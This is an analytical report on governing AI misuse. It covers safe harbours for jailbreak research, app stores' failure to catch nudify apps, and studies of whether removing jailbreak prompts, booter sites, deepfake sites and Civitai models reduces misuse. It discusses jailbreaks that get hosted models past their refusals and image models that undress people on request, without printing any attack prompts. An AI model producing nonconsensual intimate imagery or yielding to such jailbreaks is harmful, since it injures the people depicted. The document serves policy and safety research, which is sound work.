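Researchers who test a model without the provider's permission can lose their accounts or be sued for breaking the provider's terms. In 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend people who do safety research in good faith and follow disclosure rules. They wanted the protection to cover independent researchers, not just those a company had picked. Many software makers already promise not to sue people who report ordinary security flaws, but getting a chatbot to write something forbidden may not count as finding a security flaw.

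US law leaves part of this gap open. In October 2024 the Library of Congress refused to exempt research on generative AI from section 1201, the ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that companies' control over their own platforms, such as the power to ban accounts, was the main obstacle for researchers, and that an exemption wouldn't change that control.

Providers have mostly responded by giving permission through specific programmes. OpenAI lets approved applicants attack its biology safeguards under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic invites reports of cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. HackerOne also lets companies offer a separate safe harbour for AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic's older reporting programme offered the standard safe harbour, but the field for the AI one was empty (Anthropic, 2026). That programme was closing, so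 the empty field doesn't show that Anthropic had rejected the AI safe harbour.

A broad promise would carry some risk for providers, because a criminal whose account they suspended could claim to be a researcher. Providers could reduce that risk by requiring private reports and excluding anyone who sells a jailbreak or uses it to harm somebody. But one company's promise doesn't bind the others, so a researcher who wants to test a jailbreak on models from across the industry needs permission from each provider.

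## What app stores teach

Apple and Google control how most people install software on their phones, and they can refuse to distribute an app. Even so, researchers who searched both companies' stores in 2026 kept finding apps that could undress women in photos, which both companies forbid. Many of these apps looked like ordinary photo editors until someone typed a request to undress a person, so reviewers at a prompt site or chatbot store could easily miss the same kind of problem.

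### Where the stores' power comes from

The most important control is over installation. An iPhone normally runs only apps with a digital signature that Apple accepts, and in most countries the App Store is the only ordinary place to get them. In one month in spring 2026, Apple blocked 2.9 million attempts to install or open apps from unapproved sources, according to its *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). Android is more open, but Google's scanner, Play Protect, also checks apps from outside Google's store.

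Developers have few ways to reach iPhone customers outside the App Store, so Apple can demand proof of identity, an annual fee and a review of each new version. It also handles most payments inside apps and takes a share. If Apple removes an app or closes a developer's account, the developer loses nearly all those customers. PromptBase has less power over its sellers, because a banned seller can post the same prompt on Discord the same day.

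### What the official figures show

In 2025 Apple reviewed 9.1 million submissions and rejected 2.09 million (23%), according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. Apple cited performance, which covers problems such as crashes and missing information, in most of the rejections (about 1.35 million). It cited safety in 151,159. Apple later approved 387,087 of the rejected submissions.

In 2025, Apple also removed 166,899 apps that were already in the store, about twice the 82,509 that AppleInsider's *Millions of apps were denied by Apple in 2024 amid fraud crackdown* reports for 2024. Of the apps removed in 2025, Apple removed 90,608 for fraud and 72,271 in a clean-up of outdated apps. It cited sexual content for only 360. Nearly 59,000 of the removed apps had changed after approval, such as a calculator that turned into a tool for financial fraud.

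Developers appealed 26,305 removals and Apple restored 423 apps, or 1.6%. Apple says most of the appeals came from developers it had removed for fraud or illegality. Apple judges these appeals itself, so the low rate doesn't prove that the other removals were correct. But the figures give outsiders a starting point that the studies of chatbot stores didn't have.

Google reports that it kept 1.75 million rule-breaking apps off Google Play in 2025, down from 2.36 million in 2024, and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. Google says the number of blocked apps fell because better defences discourage people from trying, according to Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps*. It could also have fallen because Google caught a smaller share of rule-breaking apps. As with the GPT Store, outsiders can't calculate that share.

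### Malware inside and outside Google Play

The best independent comparison is now several years old. In *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2021), Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge used records from 12 million Android devices, collected over four months in 2019 by a company that sells security software. Google Play accounted for 87% of all installations but 67% of unwanted ones, a category that includes intrusive advertising software as well as malware. An installation from anywhere else was therefore about 3.3 times as likely to be unwanted:

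(33 ÷ 13) ÷ (67 ÷ 87) ≈ 3.3

Google Play was safer per installation and still the largest source of unwanted apps, because so many people used it.

Google's own comparison is far more favourable to Google Play. In August 2025 it said it had found over 50 times more malware from "internet-sideloaded sources", such as websites, than on Google Play. That comparison leaves out rival stores and preinstalled apps, which the researchers included, and covers only malware rather than all unwanted software. Google also flagged 27 million malicious apps from outside its store in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google rejected nearly two million Android apps*, but calculating a rate would also require the number of harmless apps people installed from the same places.

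### Apps that undress people

The Tech Transparency Project, an American group that investigates large technology companies, tested "nudify" apps three times in 2026. It used AI-generated pictures of fictional women and tried to get each app to undress them. Its January and April counts include apps that only put a woman in a bikini or other minimal clothing.

| Report | Where the apps came from | Apps that could undress people | Downloads | Revenue |
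|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Searches such as "nudify", and a list from CNBC | 55 on Google Play and 47 on the App Store, 64 in all | 705 million | $117 million |
| April | Top ten results for seven search terms | 20 on Google Play and 18 on the App Store | 483 million | $122 million |
| October | Top 15 results for 14 terms, using accounts for a 13-year-old | 135 across both stores | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

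The October search included broad terms like "AI photo editor", and the totals cover everything people did with the apps, most of which was probably innocent, so the jump doesn't mean the problem grew thirtyfold. The stores take up to 30% of in-app payments, which would be at most $35 million for the January group over the apps' lifetimes.

When the January report came out, Apple said it had removed 28 apps and Google removed 31, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*. Apple later restored two, according to CNBC reporting summarised by techyes. After the April report, Apple removed another 15 and Google seven.

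Some apps from January that were on Google Play in April had improved. DreamFace and RemakeFace no longer made nude images but still made bikini pictures, and so did a third app, Collart. Complaints therefore got some developers to fix their apps. But both stores were acting on lists from outsiders, much as OpenAI did with GPTracker's list.

The stores also promoted these apps. In April an advertisement for a nudify app was the top result in three of the Apple searches, and Apple's suggested search terms led to nine more apps, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*. By October both companies had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake". Searches from each teenage account still turned up dozens of apps, even with parental controls on, because the stores base age ratings on what developers say about their own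 apps. Apps the companies then removed kept working on the test phones, according to Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026).

In July San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, gave Apple and Google 28 days to remove 13 nudify apps. His letters focused on the payments that the stores process and share in, according to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026). This resembles the argument that overcame the Section 230 defense in the casino-app case. California's law on sexual deepfakes allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, which could exceed a store's 30% commission on a small app. Apple removed three of the apps, and Google said it had already deleted hundreds of apps with similar features.

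### What the reviewers missed

Apple describes the problem mainly as "bait-and-switch", meaning that a developer hides a feature during review and turns it on afterwards. Some apps do this, but an app can also pass review without hiding anything. DreamFace offered talking avatars and dance videos made from a photo and a typed description, and its free version produced a topless video when testers asked for one. A reviewer who tried only harmless requests would have seen nothing wrong.

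Developers may not know what their apps can do either. A developer in Tokyo told the Tech Transparency Project that he had "no idea" Grok, the model behind his chat app, would make such images. An app like this sends requests to a model on somebody else's server, so the app's behaviour can change without a new version for Apple to review.

Stores could use the researchers' method by running a set of artificial photos and forbidden requests through every app that makes or edits images and scanning the results for nudity. They could repeat the tests after approval. Each request needs several attempts, because a model may refuse it once and grant it later. If a forbidden request works one time in five, a single attempt misses the problem 80% of the time, while ten independent attempts miss it about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Apple receives about 25,000 submissions a day, so it would have to automate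 most of this testing.

Apple changed its rules on October 16, three days after the researchers asked for comment. It announced that apps must "proactively prevent and remove" nonconsensual intimate images, including those made with AI. Rijo (2026) points out in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* that the guideline itself is less forceful. It requires filtering, a way to report content and a way to block abusive users. Under it, developers who lack appropriate safeguards or don't fix violations after notice may be breaking Apple's code of conduct. Nudify apps were already banned, so the new wording will matter only if Apple tests for them.

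### Google's plan to identify every developer

Google is extending identity checks on app developers beyond its own store. The first stage, scheduled for September 30, 2026, covers Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Android phones there are due to block normal installation of apps from unregistered developers, whether from Google Play or from stores run by phone makers such as Samsung and Xiaomi, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026). The requirement is due to cover all apps on certified devices worldwide in 2027, according to Google's *Android developer verification*. F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps, estimates that certified devices, which come with Google's services, make up over 95% of Android devices outside China.

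Developer verification is meant to "remove the cover of anonymity from bad actors", according to Google's *Android developer verification timeline*. People can still install unregistered apps through a computer or an "advanced flow" for experienced users, and Google offers limited accounts for developers who share apps with only a few people.

F-Droid objected in 2025 that the plan could end its catalogue in its present form. It distributes software written by many volunteers, can't force them to register with Google and doesn't think it should register their apps in its own name. Privacy groups such as the EFF worry about developers who have good reason to stay anonymous, such as those who make tools for avoiding censorship. A government could demand their names from Google or press it to block their apps. The advanced flow partly addresses this objection, but if most people find an app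 hard to install, fewer of those who need it will get it.

Verifying developers also helps less against nudify apps than against malware. Google says most developers on Google Play are already verified, yet researchers found these apps there three times in a year. Knowing developers' names helps a store punish them and deal with repeat offenders, but someone still has to notice what the app does.

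### Competition law and the safety argument

App stores are powerful regulators because they control installation, but that control also exposes them to claims under competition law. Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, sued Apple and Google in 2020.

A judge rejected most of Epic's case against Apple but ordered Apple to let developers direct customers to other ways of paying. In April 2025 she found that Apple had wilfully disobeyed the order. An appeals court largely agreed that December, though it said Apple might be allowed to charge some commission on those purchases. Google lost to Epic before a jury in 2023. The judge in that case ordered Google to carry rival app stores inside Google Play and give them access to its catalogue, and an appeals court upheld the order in July 2025. That November, Epic and Google proposed a settlement that would instead make it easier to install approved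 rival stores.

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones. Apple still checks these stores' apps for malware, but it can't apply most of its content rules to them. In February 2025 a pornography app became available on European iPhones through a rival store, and Apple argued that the law had exposed users, especially children, to harm.

Apple is right that its ban on pornography no longer covers every iPhone app in Europe, but competition doesn't necessarily mean more malware. Epic pointed out at trial that people can install Mac software from anywhere while Apple still scans it. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, replied that the amount of malware on the Mac was unacceptable. The Digital Markets Act permits security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate, and the order against Google let it screen rival stores for safety. According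 to Rijo, Apple's October rules block apps that facilitate human trafficking or child exploitation, both in its own store and in other iPhone stores.

The nudify apps reached users through the official stores, which further weakens the companies' case. A monopoly lets a store exclude harmful apps, but it also means the store loses few customers if it is careless.

### Which controls carry over

| Control | Site that supplies prompts as text | Store that runs the bot |
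|---|---|---|
| Installation | None, because buyers can paste the text anywhere | Only on its own service; the author can rebuild the bot elsewhere |
| Review before listing | Works if reviewers try harmful uses as well as the seller's example | Works, and the store can repeat it whenever the model or instructions change |
| Verified identity | Practical for paid sellers, but may drive free posters to other sites | Practical for paid authors and for bots connected to outside services |
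| Payment | The site can withhold a seller's money until it has checked complaints | The store can also stop tips and paid use |
| Removal | Stops new downloads from that site, but not the copies | Stops the bot for everyone at once |

PromptBase's reviews and control over payments are weaker than an app store's because its authors can leave much more easily than iPhone developers can. But Poe can keep checking a bot's answers after approval, while Apple doesn't ordinarily see what an image app's server sends to a user.

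Skill registries are closer to Android. ClawHub can delete a listing, but the skill runs on the user's computer, where the agent software decides whether to load it. The maker of that software could act as Google does and have the agent refuse skills that are unsigned or on a shared blocklist. This would also cover skills from other registries and copies people had already installed. But it would give the agent's maker power over every registry, so open-source developers would probably raise the same objections that F-Droid has.

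## Whether removing prompts and sellers reduces misuse

The main objection to removing a jailbreak prompt is that people can repost such a short text in a private group or on another site, or switch to an open-weight model that needs no jailbreak. Some Discord users were already keeping their prompts off public sites in 2023. Supporters of removal reply that most people who misuse AI are casual users, who will give up if they have to search harder.

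Nobody appears to have tested either claim on a prompt site. The closest evidence, from other illicit online services and from image models, suggests that removal can drive out some sellers and users, but that total activity often recovers quickly or doesn't fall.

### Police action against denial-of-service sites

A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it goes offline. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month and customers need little skill, so the business resembles the sale of jailbroken access. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domains. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that within three days, one of the seized booters had a new domain that ranked among the world's million most popular websites.

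A larger operation began in December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. A second wave in May 2023 took 13 more. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, measured the effects with several independent records of attacks. They also ran the page to which police redirected anyone who visited the seized sites.

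After the first wave, attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%, but they recovered within about six weeks. The second wave had little measurable effect. If attacks otherwise happened at a steady rate, the first wave prevented about 2% to 5% of a year's total. The true figure may be lower, because attacks often dip around Christmas anyway.

The operation hurt the sellers more than these totals show. Of the 48 booters hit in the first wave, 23 never returned, and at least one operator started looking for freelance programming work. The others typically returned within a day, but their new sites attracted 80% to 90% less traffic than the old ones. Attacks recovered anyway, partly because new booters opened. The two largest booters by self-reported attacks, which together accounted for more than half of the reported total, also survived both waves.

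Most visitors to the seized sites seem to have been casual users. Only about 2% of visits came through a public proxy, which hides the user's address, and none came through Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. Three-quarters of the addresses connected to only one of the seized sites. Either enough of these people found another booter, or more committed customers made up for those who didn't.

A much cheaper measure aimed at customers had a longer effect. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for those six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect vanished soon after the adverts stopped. Similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. A search engine could show a warning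 to people looking for jailbreaks, but it would be less persuasive because using a jailbreak is often legal.

Booters and access resellers like Kriminal.ai need servers, so their operators have to rebuild after a seizure. Someone who loses a listing on a prompt site can repost the text in seconds, so removing listings will probably have less effect than seizures had on booters.

### The disruption of Kiwi Farms

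Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members have organised harassment campaigns against individuals. In September 2022, the internet company Cloudflare stopped protecting the forum from denial-of-service attacks after a public campaign by a Canadian trans activist whom members had targeted. Several other companies then stopped serving it too. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) found in *No Easy Way Out* that the forum went completely offline for about a week in September and again in October.

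By the end of the year the forum was back, with about half its earlier posts, active users and traffic. Discussion moved to Telegram during the outages but returned once the forum was up, and the researchers found no significant shift to its main rival. The drop was larger and lasted longer than the one caused by the booter seizures.

The study is weaker evidence that casual users give up easily. The researchers report that about 87% of casual members left, compared with about half of the core members. But their totals show that they counted everyone outside the core who had posted since 2013 as a casual member, and many of these people had probably stopped posting years before the disruption.

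The campaign also gave the forum publicity. Search interest rose sevenfold after Cloudflare's decision, and nearly 1,500 newcomers joined in the following months. They soon posted about as often as the core members. More people could likewise learn about a jailbreak forum from a well-publicised ban.

Reddit controls everything that members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak posted there, so after the ban they can regroup on another site but have to rebuild the collection from whatever they saved. The owner of Kiwi Farms, by contrast, had his own copy of the forum and could restore it elsewhere.

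### The closure of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes, a site for sexual deepfakes, grew out of Reddit's 2018 ban on its main deepfake forum and opened a week after it. The site closed in May 2025 because of lost data and the withdrawal of a "critical service provider", according to a homepage notice reported in NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier.

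In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied three other sites where people share or request sexual deepfakes. They used other pornography sections on each site to estimate how many posts the deepfake sections would have had without the closure and the new law. One site, which they don't name, had 737 more posts a week than expected. A second had 103 more in its AI section, and 4chan's "Adult Requests" board had 3,294 more. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86% asked for sexual fakes of real people.

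The researchers conclude that activity moved to other sites, but migration alone can't explain increases this large. They cite a count of 48,734 posts on MrDeepFakes, which averages only about 130 a week over the site's seven years. MrDeepFakes may have been busier towards the end, and a request on 4chan is easier to post than a finished video, but the gap between that average and the increases is still wide. Better AI generators may have contributed, since they would increase posts in the deepfake sections without affecting ordinary pornography. The rise on the first site also began in March, before either event.

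The study is therefore good evidence that the closure and the law together didn't reduce activity on these sites, but weaker evidence that they caused the increase. People could also still easily make new fakes. Ten leading undressing sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025).

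### Where Civitai's models went

Civitai's removal of models of real people in May 2025 is probably the closest parallel to removing prompts, because anyone can copy a model file or a prompt. Volunteers organised on Discord to save the models before Civitai removed them. 404 Media reported that they uploaded the models to Hugging Face under names like "Test model", so a search there for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. A separate website let people look up a deleted model and find the new copy.

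Two later studies looked at archives of this kind. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight model-sharing sites for models advertised for uses that such sites prohibit or restrict. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined links posted on 4chan's "Adult Requests" board.

| Source | Date | Models considered | Removed models still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 404 Media | July 2025 | At least 50,000 models of real people deleted from Civitai | More than 5,000, on Hugging Face |
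| Cui and colleagues | January to March 2026 | About 1,430 explicit models that 4chan users shared through one archive | About 900 (63%) |
| Wang and colleagues | May 2026 | 8,318 harmful models listed by one archive | 997 (12%) |

The first row suggests that at least a tenth of the deleted models reappeared within about two months. The 63% is much higher because it covers only models that people chose to share, and people most need an archive link when the original is gone. Wang and colleagues included ordinary pornography and copyright infringement in the 12%, so it isn't a count of deepfake models alone. Only 4% of all the models they found depicted real people.

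It is unclear how much people use the reposted models. Harmful models listed by the archive averaged about 23,000 downloads, compared with 1,500 for those on Civitai, but the archive's figures may include downloads from before a model was removed. Cui and colleagues found that the models people shared were built on much the same base models as the fakes posted on the board. This suggests that people were using the shared models, but doesn't show how often.

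The move also made the archive dependent on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 archived files to 424 Hugging Face accounts, so the company could remove many of the files by acting against those accounts. The company was slow to do so in 2025. After journalists sent it links, it removed some of the models but left the most prolific uploaders' accounts open, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that some models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests.

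### What a jailbreak prompt still adds

Open-weight models have already made jailbreak prompts largely unnecessary for creating sexual deepfakes. Cui and colleagues found 24,105 such images and videos on a 4chan board in 41 days. A commercial detector attributed 42% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and two-thirds of the videos to Wan, both open-weight models. The researchers saw only a few cases of people jailbreaking a restricted service.

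Removing models of celebrities also does little to help most victims. About 56% of the fakes showed people who weren't celebrities, and current tools can make a fake from a single photograph without a special model of that person.

For text, the value of a jailbreak depends on the task. If open models are at most about a year behind closed ones, a jailbreak for the newest closed model gives a criminal a head start of no more than that. This helps little with writing emails that impersonate a bank, since older models already do that well, but it could help a lot with finding unknown software flaws. Removing prompts is most useful when they get a closed model to do something that open models can't yet do.

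A jailbreak also saves people the trouble of running a model themselves. Cui and colleagues note that Wan needs a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which many people don't have. But on 4chan these people post a photograph and ask someone else to make the fake. One user had made 780 of the items in the study. This weakens the argument that extra effort deters casual users, because they need only one skilled person willing to help.

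Those skilled people may be a better target than individual files because they are harder to replace. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) analysed 282,154 comments from 4chan threads about making sexual fakes in *It Takes a Forum*. Users who shared tutorials and answered questions were linked to 56% of the cases in which a newcomer began making fakes, though some of those newcomers would probably have learned anyway.

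### What removal costs

Public collections of jailbreaks help people build and test defences, such as Piet and colleagues' detector. Academics and small developers would lose the most if these collections disappeared because, unlike large providers, they can't find attacks in their own records.

Vetted access could preserve some of this benefit. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro published their data without naming two of the sites, and they check the identity and purpose of researchers who ask for the names. A jailbreak archive could work the same way, although it might exclude hobbyists with no institution to vouch for them.

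Broad filters would also catch a lot of fiction, such as the role-play scenarios that FlowGPT's users tagged as jailbreaks. Deleting those scenarios would do little to prevent fraud or hacking. A filter that searches for the word "jailbreak" could remove a security researcher's warning about one.

Deleting models can also hinder satire. 404 Media found two models of Vladimir Putin among those that Civitai had deleted, and people could have used them to mock him. Uploaders can easily evade word filters. Wang and colleagues found 66 models whose names disguised sensitive words, for example by replacing letters with numbers.

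### Platforms or model providers

Many researchers and campaigners want platforms to do more. Transformer argues that a company worth $4.5 billion shouldn't depend on journalists to find material that breaks its own rules. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, welcomed the end of MrDeepFakes but called it "one small brick removed from a towering wall". It wants platforms to look for abuse before anyone complains. Medeiros and colleagues think Civitai's ban shows that hosting services can act effectively.

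Wang and colleagues propose that model-sharing sites exchange hashes, or digital fingerprints of files, so that when one site removes a model the others can find their copies. This would work well for exact copies but badly for prompts, because changing a single word produces a different hash. Prompt sites would have to compare wording instead, as Shen and colleagues did when they grouped jailbreaks into families.

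The opposing view is that the weakness is in the model, so only its provider can fix it. Deleting one copy of a prompt that gets past a model's refusals leaves that weakness in place. A fix by the provider works against every copy, including those in private groups. DiamWall, one of the companies that dropped Kiwi Farms, made a similar point, saying its decision could only delay the problem.

This is a strong argument for hosted models, even if no fix is likely to make them fully resistant. But users can undo the developer's work on open-weight models. Wan's developers say they filtered inappropriate material out of its training data, but Cui and colleagues point out that people can retrain it to make explicit videos. The sites that host retrained versions of open-weight models may be the only place where anyone can intervene.

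Even for hosted models, removing a prompt can help while the provider works on a fix. It helps more if the site also sends the prompt to the provider, which may not have seen it.

### What nobody has measured

The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of a study comparing misuse before and after a prompt site or chatbot store removed prompts or bots. GPTracker recorded how quickly OpenAI removed the bots that the researchers reported, but not whether those bots' users found replacements. No study seems to have tracked where the members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak went after Reddit banned it.

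Researchers could still study Reddit's ban with Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's method. They would count new jailbreaks on Discord, X and Telegram before and after December 2025, and compare them with counts of ordinary prompts on the same services. Gasmi and colleagues' monitoring of Discord and X in early 2025 could provide part of the baseline. The counts would miss private groups, so a fall in public posts might only mean that people had become more careful.

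A model provider could measure the effect of removal more directly by searching its records for a known jailbreak and counting how many accounts used it successfully in the weeks before and after a site removed it. If the number fell and those accounts didn't switch to another jailbreak, removal would have worked, at least on that provider's models. None of the studies described here had access to such records.

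Evidence on harm is even scarcer. The Kiwi Farms researchers had no data on whether harassment outside the forum declined, and a count of jailbreak prompts wouldn't show how many people lost money to fraud.

In June 2026, US authorities seized two more deepfake sites under the Take It Down Act, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026). The seizures gave researchers a new opportunity to study displacement. Because the law had already been in force for a year, they could more easily separate the effect of closing a site from the effect of passing the law.
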